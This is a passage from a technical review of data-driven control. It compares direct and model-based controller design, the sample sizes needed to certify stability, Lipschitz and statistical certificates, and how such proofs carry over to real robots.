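1. Fit three matrices to the first half. Assign each sample to the matrix that predicts it best, refit each matrix to its samples, and repeat.
2. Count how many predictions in the second half are off by more than 0.005. This gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on how often such errors occur in general.
3. Compute V for the fitted model, and add a margin for the prediction errors and the noise.

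Finding the best three matrices is NP-hard in general, so step 1 may return a poor fit. The proof is still valid because step 2 tests whatever model step 1 returns.

The indirect method certified stability from about 800 samples, while the direct method needed about 2,200. The indirect method was also faster, because every sample adds another matrix inequality to the problem the direct method solves.

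The difference in statistical tests may explain much of this gap. If none of 400 held-out predictions fails, the true failure rate is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. The direct method checks V on the same samples it used to choose V's 15 coefficients, so the theorem gives a looser bound on the failure rate, which falls to 1% only at about 2,200 samples. A direct method that also held out half of its data might need far fewer samples.

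### One bad sample

In a second experiment, one sample in 250 had noise with a standard deviation of 1, a thousand times the usual level. The magnitude of such noise is typically about twice that of the starting state. Only the indirect method certified stability.

The direct method fails here because V has to satisfy its condition on every sample. Suppose the true loop is x⁺ = 0.5x and a faulty sensor once reads 1.5 after a start at x = 1. V = x² then appears to rise from 1 to 2.25, so γ can't be less than 1.5, however many other samples show the state halving. Collecting more data makes this worse because it brings in more outliers, and a recording of 2,200 samples would contain about nine.

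The indirect method discarded the 5% of samples with the largest errors each time it refitted the matrices. Outliers in the second half still counted as failed predictions, but the proof allows a small failure rate. Ordinary least squares would have been more sensitive to outliers, so the trimming explains part of the indirect method's success. Vuille and colleagues suggest that direct methods could also discard some samples, but leave this to future work.

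Better analysis can also help the direct approach. In a third experiment, with noise of up to 0.1, an earlier direct bound never certified the network because it includes a worst-case noise term that does not shrink with more data. Vuille and colleagues derived a new bound that lets the engineer drop this term in exchange for a larger allowance elsewhere. The new bound certified stability from about 7,500 samples.

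### Two routes to the same controller

For LQR, the direct and model-based methods are equivalent under the right restriction on the weights. Dörfler and colleagues use the direct formula X⁺G for the closed loop and require G to be the smallest weight matrix that gives the right states and inputs. In the three-test example, the weights for a gain K are then 0.5, 0.5 and K, so the closed loop is 0.55 + 0.65 + K = 1.2 + K. Least squares on the same data gives a = 1.2 and b = 1, so the model-based closed loop is also 1.2 + K.

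With the smallest weights, X⁺G equals Â + B̂K, where Â and B̂ are the least-squares estimates, so direct LQR returns exactly the certainty-equivalent controller for any noise, as long as the data satisfy the rank condition. Dörfler and colleagues also replace the restriction to the smallest weights with a penalty on the part of G that the restriction would remove. Above a certain penalty weight, the result is the same. Lower penalty weights allow the design to depart from the least-squares fit.

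Zhang, Wang and Jungers (2026), in *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control*, prove a similar result for data that barely satisfy the rank condition or fail it. Their direct method is equivalent to certainty equivalence with *ridge regression*, which adds γ times the squared size of the coefficients to the fitting error. The number of unknowns doesn't grow with the length of the recording.

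Ridge regression makes the calculation more reliable, but it shrinks the estimates. With γ = 1, the three tests give a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, so the unstable plant looks stable. If the cost is x² + 10u² per step, the resulting gain is only −0.095, and the true closed loop is x⁺ = 1.105x, which is unstable. The engineer has to choose γ carefully whether the gain is calculated from a model or directly from the data.

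In predictive control, the *Bridging* analysis derives the direct problem from the indirect one by dropping two requirements: that the model has a fixed order, and that future inputs cannot affect past outputs. Two penalties replace identification. One keeps predictions close to the least-squares fit, and the other, on the sum of the absolute weights, limits complexity. *On the equivalence of direct and indirect data-driven predictive control approaches* (2024) shows that, for any training data, several direct schemes have the same optimal plan as one indirect problem. That problem uses a least-squares predictor, with penalties for departing from its predictions and for using inputs and initial conditions unlike those in the data.

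When a method that uses a model and one that doesn't return the same controller from the same recording, skipping the model removes a step from the calculation but doesn't change how much data is needed.

### Learning from costs alone

Like direct LQR, model-free reinforcement learning skips the identification step, but it also uses less of the information in the data. Direct LQR uses every recorded state transition, whereas policy gradient learns mainly from the total cost of each run. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, measured how much more data policy gradient needs as a result.

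They first considered estimating the value function of a gain that already stabilises the plant. For a linear plant with positive definite cost weights, this function is xᵀPx up to a scale factor, and it is also a Lyapunov function. The model-based method fits the closed-loop matrix and solves the Lyapunov equation for P. The model-free method, *least-squares temporal difference learning*, estimates P from observed states and costs without fitting the dynamics.

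On long recordings, the model-free estimate always had a larger expected squared error than the model-based one. For one family of plants with n states, it needed about n times as many samples. The number of equations each transition provides may explain the difference. With ten states, the closed-loop matrix has 100 unknowns and each transition gives ten equations, while P has 55 unknowns and each transition gives only one.

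Tu and Recht compared certainty equivalence with policy gradient for finding a good gain on a family of stable plants with no penalty on the input. The result depends on the *baseline*, a quantity that policy gradient subtracts from the observed cost to reduce noise. The table gives the number of runs policy gradient needs relative to certainty equivalence, ignoring constants, for d inputs and runs of T steps.

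| Baseline | Ratio | With n = 10, d = 5, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (almost none) | T²n² | 40,000 |
| Value function | Tn | 200 |
| Advantage function | d | 5 |

The last two baselines assume the engineer knows the value or advantage function exactly, which favours policy gradient. Tu and Recht also prove that, for this family, no method in a broad class can improve on certainty equivalence by more than a constant factor.

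The family is narrow, and it leaves out the main difficulty here, which is that a bad gain can make the cost infinite. That can't happen in these problems because the runs have a fixed length and the plants are stable without control. The result is strong evidence that ignoring the transitions wastes data, but it doesn't measure how much data a stability proof would require.

### Low cost is not the same as stability

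In the simulations of Dean and colleagues, certainty equivalence often had a lower cost than robust synthesis when it worked, but it failed more often. Dörfler and colleagues tested the same three-state plant with a much smaller penalty on control effort. They ran 100 trials at each noise level, with 20 samples per trial. All three designs in the table have a direct formulation. The robust one penalises weights that would let noise break the Lyapunov inequality, and the mixed one adds the certainty-equivalence penalty to this. Each cell gives the share of trials with a stabilising controller, then the median extra cost compared with the optimum, which is defined only for stabilising controllers.

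| Noise standard deviation | Certainty equivalence | Robust | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0.3% | 100%, 0.7% | 100%, 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 100%, 2.4% | 100%, 3.7% | 100%, 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 97%, 14% | 100%, 24% | 100%, 12% |
| 1 | 84%, 26% | 100%, 63% | 100%, 29% |

At the highest noise level, certainty equivalence has the lowest median cost, but it failed to stabilise the plant in 16 trials. The difference between the controllers comes from how each design treats uncertainty, not from whether it uses a model, since an engineer could compute all three without one.

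Dörfler and colleagues also give a test that can prove stability from one recording if the total size of the noise has a known bound. In the three-test example, the test proves that K = −0.7 is stabilising if the square root of the sum of the squared disturbances is below 0.50, and the actual value was 0.14.

Krishnan and Pasqualetti, and Tu and Recht, studied control cost, while Vuille and colleagues studied certification. The first two results don't imply that direct design would eventually certify more, and the third doesn't imply that an identified model would give a controller with lower control cost.

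### What would settle it for nonlinear plants

Samari and colleagues consider indirect methods mainly suited to linear systems, because accurate nonlinear models are hard to identify. The *Bridging* experiments seem to support this. On a simulated predator–prey system with 2,415 noise-free samples, the direct method's cost stayed roughly constant as the dynamics became more nonlinear, while the indirect method's cost rose sharply. On the noisy linear plant, the direct method deteriorated above a noise level of about 2%, while the indirect method barely changed.

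The indirect method in the predator–prey test had to use a linear model with four states. The true dynamics contain only the two populations, their product and the input, and an engineer who knew this could identify the dynamics exactly from four suitable samples. The test therefore compares a flexible linear predictor with a restrictive one, and is weak evidence about nonlinear identification. It also measured only the cost of a plan applied without feedback.

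A fair test would give both approaches the same recordings from the same nonlinear plants and the same prior knowledge, such as a list of possible functions or a limit on how steep the dynamics are. Both would use held-out data and fitting methods that tolerate outliers. Each would then produce a controller and a region of attraction certified at the same confidence level. The main result would be the size of the certified region for each number of samples, with closed-loop cost reported separately.

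The test should also include cases where the prior knowledge is wrong, such as a tank whose dynamics include an x⁵ term that the list omits, and count how often each route certifies states from which the true plant diverges. If identification still certified larger regions from the same data, without more false certificates, the reason to skip the model would be convenience. If identification produced many more false certificates in these cases and the direct route did not, engineers would have a reason to collect the extra samples the direct route needs.

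## What must be assumed before finite data can prove stability?

Any such comparison has to give both routes some prior knowledge, because a finite recording proves nothing about an arbitrary nonlinear plant.

### A plant hidden between the samples

Suppose an engineer tests a closed loop at x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on to 1, without noise, and the state halves every time. The loop x⁺ = 0.5x fits these samples, and V = x² falls along its trajectories. A second loop is identical except between 0.5 and 0.6, where its graph climbs from 0.25 at x = 0.5 to 0.55 at x = 0.55, then drops to 0.3 at x = 0.6. This loop is also continuous and agrees with every sample, but it maps 0.55 to itself, so a plant that starts there never gets closer to 0.

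The same construction works for any finite recording and any number of states. Altering the loop near an unsampled state, in a neighbourhood too small to contain a sample, can create an equilibrium that the data do not reveal. More data only shrink the neighbourhood around this hidden equilibrium. Lian (2023) notes in *Data-driven Methods for Control* that a stability analysis based on a fixed dataset has to cover infinitely many possible dynamics.

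The altered loop has to be steep to reach 0.55. It rises by 0.3 over 0.05, a slope of 6, although the samples suggest a slope of 0.5. An engineer who knows that the slope never exceeds 5 can rule out this equilibrium.

### What each assumption adds

Under u = −0.7x, the tank's true closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + x³. In two samples, the state goes from 0.2 to 0.108 and from 0.4 to 0.264. The table shows where these samples prove that V = x² decreases.

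| Assumption about the loop | Exact samples | Errors of up to 0.005 in the next state |
|---|---|---|
| None | only at 0.2 and 0.4 | only at 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Linear | the samples contradict it | the samples contradict it |
| Combination of x and x³ | up to 0.707 either side of the target | up to 0.64 either side |
| Slope at most 1.58 within 0.6 of the target | from x = 0.17 to 0.6 | from x = 0.17 to 0.6 |

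The two samples contradict the linear assumption, because the state shrinks by a factor of 0.54 in one and 0.66 in the other. With only the first sample, the engineer would have concluded that the tank is stable from every starting state, but it diverges when started at 0.8. A library of functions also determines the loop at every state, and the engineer can likewise fail to notice that the library lacks a term.

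With a slope limit, each sample can prove that the state decreases only for states near that sample. The second sample, at x = 0.4, implies that the next state is at most 0.264 + 1.58|x − 0.4|, which is less than x when x is between 0.35 and 0.6. The first sample gives the same result between 0.17 and 0.35. Negative states require additional samples.

The matrix S-lemma and the Gaussian-process bands from earlier sections both combine a noise bound with an assumption about the plant, because a noise bound alone doesn't limit how the plant can behave at states not in the data.

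### How dense the samples must be

*Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data* (Tacchi, Lian and Jones, 2023) gives a necessary condition in continuous time. If the plant moves at speed s at a sample, and its dynamics have Lipschitz constant M, the speed can't reach zero within s/M of that sample. Every state in the region must lie within this distance of at least one sample, using the speed at that sample, because otherwise the data can't rule out an equilibrium there.

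For ẋ = −x with a Lipschitz bound of M = 2, a sample at x excludes equilibria between 0.5x and 1.5x. Five well-placed samples cover the range from 0.01 to 1. If the engineer knows only that M is at most 4, the same range takes ten. No finite number of samples can cover the range all the way to zero, because the plant slows down as it approaches the target. Tacchi and colleagues therefore assume that the target is asymptotically stable and that the engineer already knows a small set from which the plant converges, so the data only have to show how far the region of attraction extends.

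With several states, ruling out equilibria isn't enough, since a plant can also circle forever. The decrease of V needs its own check. Let q(x) be the rate at which V changes, and suppose that q is at most −m at every sample, that every state is within r of a sample, and that q has Lipschitz constant K. Then q(x) ≤ −m + Kr everywhere, so V falls throughout the region if

Kr < m.

Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018) derive a suitable K in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*. It is the steepest slope of V times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, plus the highest speed times the Lipschitz constant of V's gradient. For ẋ = −x and V = x² on |x| ≤ 1, this gives K = 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. At x = 0.1, V falls at a rate of 0.02, so a sample there covers a distance of 0.02/4 = 0.005 on either side. A uniform grid that certifies everything from 0.1 to 1 therefore needs a spacing of about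 0.01, or roughly 100 points per unit of length.

At a thousand measurements a second, measuring every point on a grid with 100 points per axis takes ten seconds for a system with two states (10⁴ points) and 32 years for a system with six (10¹² points).

### Placing samples where they help

Sampling only where the existing data are inconclusive can work much better than using a uniform grid. The algorithm in Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues' *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction* (2026) starts with three samples. It adds one wherever the data and the Lipschitz bound still allow an equilibrium, then searches for a Lyapunov function V that is affine on each triangle of a mesh. Where the search can't make V decrease, the algorithm adds more samples.

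The algorithm used 147 samples to certify 49.8% of the true region of attraction for a damped pendulum, and 370 samples to certify 45.5% for a Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time. Both systems have only two state variables, and each sample was an exact measurement of the state's rate of change at a point the algorithm chose.

These two certificates have a gap. The algorithm checks the decrease only at the corners of each triangle. This covers the interior if the triangles line up with the pieces of the error bound, but Khattabi and colleagues relaxed that requirement in the experiments.

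The earlier method of Tacchi and colleagues does cover the interior. Suppose that the velocity of a one-state plant is −0.5 at x = 0.3 and −0.6 at x = 1, with M = 1. Neither sample alone proves that the velocity is negative on the whole interval from 0 to 1. But if we weight the two bounds by 0.7 and 0.3, the velocity is at most

0.7(−0.5 + |x − 0.3|) + 0.3(−0.6 + |x − 1|).

This expression is convex, so its largest value on the interval occurs at an endpoint. It equals −0.02 at 0 and −0.04 at 1, which completes the proof. The weights come from a convex program. The resulting bound is looser than the tightest one consistent with the data, but checking the tightest one is NP-hard.

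Structure in the plant can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) certifies the subsystems of a network separately, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the size of a subsystem, not with that of the whole network. The data for each subsystem must also cover the signals that the subsystem receives from its neighbours.

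### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The steepest slope between any two recorded samples gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For the loop with the hidden equilibrium, this bound is 0.5, but the true constant is at least 6. *Sequentially learning regions of attraction from data* (2025) assumes that the engineer already knows an upper bound.

Other papers estimate the Lipschitz constant from data. *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems* (2024) fits a separate local constant around each sample. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) suggests fitting an extreme-value distribution to the largest slopes observed. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the stability guarantee holds only with the probability that the estimated constant is valid. All of these estimates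 need some assumption that the steepest parts of the plant resemble the parts in the data, and the hidden equilibrium violates that assumption.

Khattabi and colleagues recommend overestimating the maximum slope, although this requires more samples. An estimate below the slopes already observed contradicts the data, so the engineer will notice the error, but an estimate between the observed slopes and the true maximum produces a false certificate without warning.

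### Confidence and coverage

Statistical certificates do not need the Lipschitz constant, but they give a weaker guarantee. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) draw n starting states at random, record the trajectories, and fit a function V that decreases along all of them with some margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of new starting states whose trajectories violate the decrease condition is at most of order k/n, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of adjustable parameters in V. *Scenario* bounds have the same form and sharper constants, but they require the search for V to be convex. A quadratic V for six state variables has 21 coefficients, so reducing the fraction of violations to about 1% takes a few thousand trajectories.

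Here δ is the probability of drawing a misleading random dataset. The violating fraction is a property of the plant and the candidate V, and it remains even if the dataset is good. "99% confidence" therefore doesn't mean that 99% of starting states are safe.

Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, report both numbers for the velocity controller of a UR5e robot arm. They fitted V to 99 trajectories and tested it on 499 others. With 99% confidence, at most 7.39% of trajectories violate the condition. Their formula adds the observed violation rate to an allowance for chance,

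√(log(1/δ)/(2·499)),

which is 6.79% for δ = 0.01. The observed rate was therefore about 0.6%, or three trajectories. An exact binomial calculation with three violations would give a bound of about 2%.

With their formula, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% would raise the bound only to 12.4%. Cutting the allowance by a factor of ten would take a hundred times as many tests. The condition is also relaxed, because it lets V rise once V is below about 0.0055. That value corresponds to a velocity error of up to 0.36, when the starting velocities ranged from 0 to 1.

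Boffi and colleagues got a smaller fraction with far more data. They simulated a four-legged robot recovering from a push and trained V on 50,000 trajectories. In the median trial, they used 10,000 test trajectories to establish with 99% confidence that at most 1.11% of trajectories violate the condition.

### Why a small violating set can matter

Sampling whole trajectories can reveal a failure that sampling individual states misses. Suppose a plant follows ẋ = −x except within 0.0005 of x = 0.5, where its velocity rises slightly above zero. V = x² then fails to fall on at most 0.1% of the states between 0 and 1, and a thousand random states would miss this patch 37% of the time. But about half of random trajectories would start above the patch and get stuck there, so sampling trajectories would reveal the problem almost immediately.

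If V decreases along 99% of trajectories, those trajectories converge, but the starting states of the other 1% may fill a whole region, as can also happen in simulated tests of RL policies. That region can be wide despite its small volume. In six dimensions, for example, a ball with 1% of another ball's volume has 46% of its radius.

Liu and colleagues show that trajectories still end up near the target even if V rises on some patches, provided that the plant never stands still in the region, each connected patch has a small enough volume, and V never rises too fast. By the Lipschitz constants, if V is rising at some state, it must also fail to fall at the required rate throughout a ball of known radius around that state. So wherever V rises along a trajectory, the patch must contain a tube of that radius around the trajectory. A small patch can contain only a short tube, and a plant that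 keeps moving soon leaves it. V can rise a little on the way through, but it falls by more afterwards. The stuck plant above doesn't meet these conditions because its velocity reaches zero.

Boffi and colleagues instead assume *incremental stability*, which limits how far apart trajectories from nearby starting states can get. If the starting states whose trajectories violate the decrease condition fill only a small volume, each has a non-violating one nearby, and the two trajectories stay close. The decrease condition then holds, at a slightly slower rate, everywhere except near the edge of the region and in a ball around the target. Shrinking that ball to radius ζ takes on the order of k·ζ^(−2p) trajectories for p states. For ζ = 0.1, this is 10⁴k with two states and 10¹²k with six, so the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the number of states, as the size of a grid does.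 Boffi and colleagues consider this growth unavoidable without more structure.

Incremental stability is also a strong assumption. If the distance between any two trajectories goes to zero, every trajectory converges to the equilibrium, so little is left to prove. The data then mainly provide a Lyapunov function and a convergence rate.

In *Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions*, Siegelmann, Paganini and Mallada (2026) drop this assumption and let V rise temporarily, as long as the trajectory returns to a lower level within a fixed time. For an exponentially stable plant, any norm then works as V outside a small ball around the target, so no search for V is needed. Certifying everything between radius ε and radius R takes on the order of Mᵈ·log(R/ε) trajectories for d states, which is still exponential in d. Here M is a constant that grows as the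 certified rate of convergence approaches the true one. Making the ball a hundred times smaller adds a fixed number of trajectories, whereas under the bound of Boffi and colleagues it multiplies the number by 10⁸ for two states.

### Estimating the worst case

In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) try to bound the largest rate of change of V anywhere in the region. If the bound is negative, there are no violating states. Their method runs many searches from random states, each moving towards higher rates with some random noise. It groups the results into blocks, keeps the highest value from each, and fits an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. Resampling the data gives a confidence bound on that upper end.

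The method was applied to a system with 500 states, far more than SMT solvers or sum-of-squares programming can handle, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. However, its searches need the plant's equations, so it checks a model faster but doesn't certify an unknown plant.

The confidence level also holds only if the searches explore the region well, the worst state is isolated, and a small set around the target is certified separately. Zanotta and colleagues call the result a conditional certificate because they can't verify the first condition from finite runs. The method would fail if every search missed a narrow peak, much as a grid fails when it misses the hidden equilibrium.

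The maximum is also harder to estimate when the system has many states. For an ordinary smooth peak in 500 dimensions, the paper's theorem gives the distribution a shape parameter of −2/500 = −0.004. The estimated maximum is then 250 times the fitted scale above the fitted location, so a small error in the shape parameter can change the estimate greatly.

### Linear plants that are hard to learn

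Assuming the plant is linear removes the problem of unseen states, but noise can still make the amount of data needed very large. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some linear plants, any method needs exponentially many samples to reliably find a stabilising gain.

One example is a chain of n states. The input acts on the last state, each state acts on the one before it a step later, and every link multiplies the signal by μ < 1. The first state doesn't decay by itself, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs it. Two versions of the plant differ only in the sign of the final link. The gain on the first state must be negative to stabilise one version and positive to stabilise the other, so the engineer has to learn the sign. But by the time the input reaches the first state, it has shrunk to μⁿ of its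 original size and the noise masks it.

If the mean squared input is at most σ², the number of samples N must satisfy

Nσ² ≥ ½·(1/μ)^(2n−2)·((1 − μ)/μ)²·log(1/(3δ)),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 970 samples with six states and 249,000 with ten. Each extra state multiplies the requirement by four. Without noise, a persistently exciting recording of 13 samples would identify the six-state plant exactly. Larger inputs reduce the number of samples, if the actuator allows them.

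The number of samples needed depends on the length of the chain, measured by the *controllability index*, which is the number of steps the inputs need to influence every state. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the number of samples grows at most exponentially with this index if every link has at least a known minimum strength. A plant with many states but enough inputs to reach them all quickly is therefore much easier to stabilize from data. Without a minimum strength, no finite number of samples is enough for all plants, since a link could be arbitrarily weak. It is an open problem whether equally hard examples exist when noise disturbs every state directly.

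### Does model-based control assume less?

A model-based proof assumes more than these data-driven proofs do, because it specifies the plant's behaviour at every state. If the model is smooth, a Lipschitz constant on a bounded region follows from it, but knowing that constant isn't enough to recover the model. The evidence for the model is also finite. If the engineer had checked x⁺ = 0.5x at ten states, the loop with the hidden equilibrium would have passed every check.

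A stronger assumption lets the engineer certify a larger region with far less data. For the tank, knowing the two functions in the dynamics made it possible to certify the whole region of attraction from two samples. For the chain of Tsiamis and colleagues, an engineer who can see how the parts connect may know the sign of the weak link without any experiment, and knowing that sign replaces hundreds or thousands of samples.

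Physical knowledge is usually better supported than a recording from one machine. Engineers have tested Newton's laws on many other machines, and those tests are evidence about what a new pendulum does between samples. The assumptions in data-driven proofs often come from physical knowledge too. For example, Khattabi and colleagues used Lipschitz bounds of 1.15 and 3.15 for the pendulum, whose equations give 1 and 3. Their proof tolerates some error in those equations, which is an advantage over trusting them exactly, but it still requires knowing roughly how steep the dynamics could be.

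The case for data-driven proofs is therefore weakest where engineers would most like to use them. If nobody understands a plant well enough to write down its equations, it is hard to see how anyone could give a trustworthy Lipschitz constant for it.

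## Does the proof hold on the physical machine?

A stability proof is only about equations, even if the engineer has justified every assumption about the plant. It carries over to the physical machine if five more conditions hold: the controller measures the full state, the actuators respond as assumed, delays are small, the plant has not changed since the modelling or data collection, and the state stays in the certified region. On most machines, at least one of these conditions is slightly violated, so the engineer needs to know how much mismatch is possible before the guarantee fails.

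### How a proof survives a small mismatch

Input-to-state stability lets the engineer calculate this. All mismatches go into the disturbance w, and the theorem that Schoellig and colleagues state requires a function V with

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −α(‖x‖) + σ(‖w‖),

where α and σ are zero at zero and increase from there. V then falls wherever α(‖x‖) exceeds σ at the largest disturbance.

With the controller u = −0.7x, the example plant follows x⁺ = 0.5x + w. If the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size, the state settles within 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 of the target, as in the first section.

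A mismatch that grows with the state is more harmful. If |w| can be as large as 0.1 + 0.1|x|, the loop factor can reach 0.6, and the state settles within 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 of zero. If the mismatch can reach 0.1 + 0.4|x|, the factor can reach 0.9 and the bound rises to 1. At 0.1 + 0.5|x|, the factor can reach 1, and the state is no longer guaranteed to stay bounded.

With several states and a quadratic V, √V behaves like a distance. Let ρ be the largest factor by which the undisturbed loop can multiply √V in one step, and let d be the largest value of √V(w) over the possible disturbances w. Then √V settles at or below d/(1 − ρ). For the two-state loop from the first section, with V = x₁² + 16x₂² and disturbances of up to 0.1 in each state, ρ is 0.81 and d is 0.41. So √V settles below 2.16, which gives |x₁| ≤ 2.16 and |x₂| ≤ 0.54. These bounds are valid but more than twice the true limits,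 which are 1.0 and 0.2.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, but the argument still works on average. If w has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the one-state example, V = x² changes on average by −0.75x² + 0.0025. The long-run average of x² is then 0.0033, and the typical deviation is about 0.06.

On a nonlinear plant, the neighbourhood also has to fit inside the certified region. For the tank with the cubic term, x⁺ = 0.5x + x³ + w, a disturbance of up to 0.1 shrinks the safe starting range from 0.71 to about 0.57, and the state settles within 0.22 of the target. A larger bound shrinks the range further, and above 0.136 no guarantee remains, because a constant push in one direction can drive the state out of the region even if it starts at the target.

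### Which proofs are more exposed

| Assumption | Example plant under u = −0.7x | More exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Full state measured | reading errors of up to 0.1 keep the state within 0.14 | data-driven |
| Actuators respond as assumed | stable if the input has 29% to 314% of its expected effect | controllers trained in an idealised simulator |
| Delays are small | stable with a delay of one step, unstable with two | about equal |
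| Plant unchanged | stable while the coefficient 1.2 stays between −0.3 and 1.7 | data-driven, slightly |
| State stays in the region | no limit, but 0.71 for the tank | data-driven, if samples are sparse |

Sensor errors affect every controller in operation, but they also corrupt the data used to design a data-driven one. In simulations of a rotary pendulum, *Direct Data Driven Control Using Noisy Measurements* (2025) found that a design that models the sensor noise had the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness among the data-driven methods tested. Its gain was close to that of the model-based design.

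High gains amplify sensor errors. Wei and colleagues allowed their certified cart-pole controller a slope of up to 84, so an error of 0.01 in the measured state could change the input by as much as 0.84. They suggest filtering the measurements first. But their proof doesn't include a filter, and Doyle's counterexample shows that adding an estimator can destroy a loop's stability margins.

Rohrs's counterexample came from fast dynamics that the design had left out, and a neural policy can be just as sensitive to them. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) trained a quadrotor policy in a simulator with ideal motors, then tested it with motor lag and thrust limits added. Its average position error was 0.86 m, compared with 0.16 m for a policy trained with these effects. The corresponding errors for a classical geometric controller were 0.23 m and 0.18 m. Data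 recorded on the real machine already include the actuator's behaviour, which helps data-driven designs if their model class can represent it.

With a one-step delay, the example loop becomes x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7(previous x). It still converges, but its oscillations shrink by only 16% a step. The more aggressive controller u = −1.2x, which reaches the target in one step when there is no delay, becomes unstable with the same delay.

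Predictive control adds delay of its own. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that state estimation, optimisation and communication must all finish before each control deadline. A trained network takes much less time to evaluate, and its training can include random delays.

*Dynamic Properties and Motion Reproducibility of a Compact Pneumatically Actuated Humanoid* (2026) reduced the tracking error of one joint on a pneumatic humanoid from 8.79 to 1.17, using a network trained on data arranged to account for the delay. The baseline was a standard PID controller that did not compensate for the delay, so the result is better evidence for modelling delay than for learning.

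If the plant changes, a stability proof may no longer hold, whether it is based on data or on a model. When a certificate covers exactly the plants consistent with the data, more data shrink that set, so the certificate tolerates less later wear. An engineer can enlarge the set by hand, but this is easier with a physical model, where a heavier payload changes a known mass.

The last assumption depends on the size of the certified region. Regions certified from data are often smaller because they extend only as far as the samples and prior knowledge allow.

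### Certificates learned from recorded flights

Shen (2025), in *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, applied a learned certificate to the altitude record of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that met severe turbulence in 2024. The method takes the tracking error e and its rate of change ė, resampled every 30 seconds, and trains a network to choose a positive definite quadratic V. It then finds the smallest ε for which V̇ ≤ ε at every sample. For a normal part of the flight, the result was

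V = 0.2425e² − 0.0268eė + 0.4804ė²,

with ε = 4.89. During the abnormal descent, training diverged and produced no certificate. Shen reports that this happened within 60 seconds of the descent becoming abnormal, which is about two samples.

However, the condition V̇ ≤ ε doesn't prove input-to-state stability, because it lets V rise forever at the rate ε. Any finite recording satisfies it for a large enough ε. Without control, the example plant's state x grows from 1 to 6.2 in ten steps. V = x² rises by at most 11.7 per step, so these ten steps would pass a discrete version of the test with ε = 12. The robot-arm certificate of Shen and colleagues also allows for noise, but it requires V to fall whenever V is above about 0.0055.

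The failure during the descent is therefore a failure of the training procedure, and Shen acknowledges that it doesn't show the aircraft was unstable. The analysis also took place after the flight, so although it shows that the software can process real flight data, it is weak evidence that such certificates can warn a crew.

### Certified controllers on hardware

Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, with a two-wheeled balancing robot that is 14 cm tall and falls over without control. Robust predictive control was too slow for the robot's onboard computer, so they trained a neural network to imitate the predictive controller.

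The network was certified with sum-of-squares programming. A ReLU unit y = max(0, s) satisfies the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y(y − s) = 0, so the proof can describe the network exactly. The proof gives a certified region of attraction, though this region is smaller than the set of states from which the predictive controller has a valid plan.

They then compared the network with LQR on the robot in five 40-second runs for each task. The table gives average errors, except in the rows marked "largest", which give the worst error in any run.

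| | LQR, standing | Network, standing | LQR, moving | Network, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position error (cm) | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Largest position error (cm) | 8.5 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 8.4 |
| Tilt-rate error (rad/s) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Largest tilt error (rad) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The network held the robot's position better but moved it more violently. The proof covers a linear model that omits the play in the robot's gears, which Detailleur and colleagues partly blame for the network exceeding its intended limits. The proof also treats the estimated state as the true one. The controller evidently tolerated both mismatches, but this doesn't follow from the proof, because nobody computed a disturbance bound that includes them. Ten runs without a fall are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

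Direct data-driven design has also worked on a real robot. *Direct Data Driven Natural Gradient Descent for Control* (2026) computed gains for a wheeled robot from 24 samples, using linear matrix inequalities like those in the section on direct design. One version of the method and a model-based LQR both performed consistently in simulation and on the robot. A second version, based on the covariance of the data, was hard to tune and less reliable on the robot. The paper gives no error figures for the hardware results. The test was also less demanding than one on the balancing robot, which falls when its wheels stop, while this robot stands still.

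### Learned controllers without a proof

In a 2024 competition, four teams controlled a real double pendulum with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2025) reports ten trials per controller on each of two tasks. In both tasks, the pendulum had to swing up from hanging and stay upright despite random pushes. The main motor was at the elbow in one task (the acrobot) and at the shoulder in the other (the pendubot). The robustness scores come from simulations with model errors, noise, delays and pushes, and the best possible score is 1.

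| Controller | Acrobot, simulated robustness | Acrobot, real successes | Pendubot, simulated robustness | Pendubot, real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.61 | 10 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.91 | 10 of 10 |
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.77 | 7 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 |

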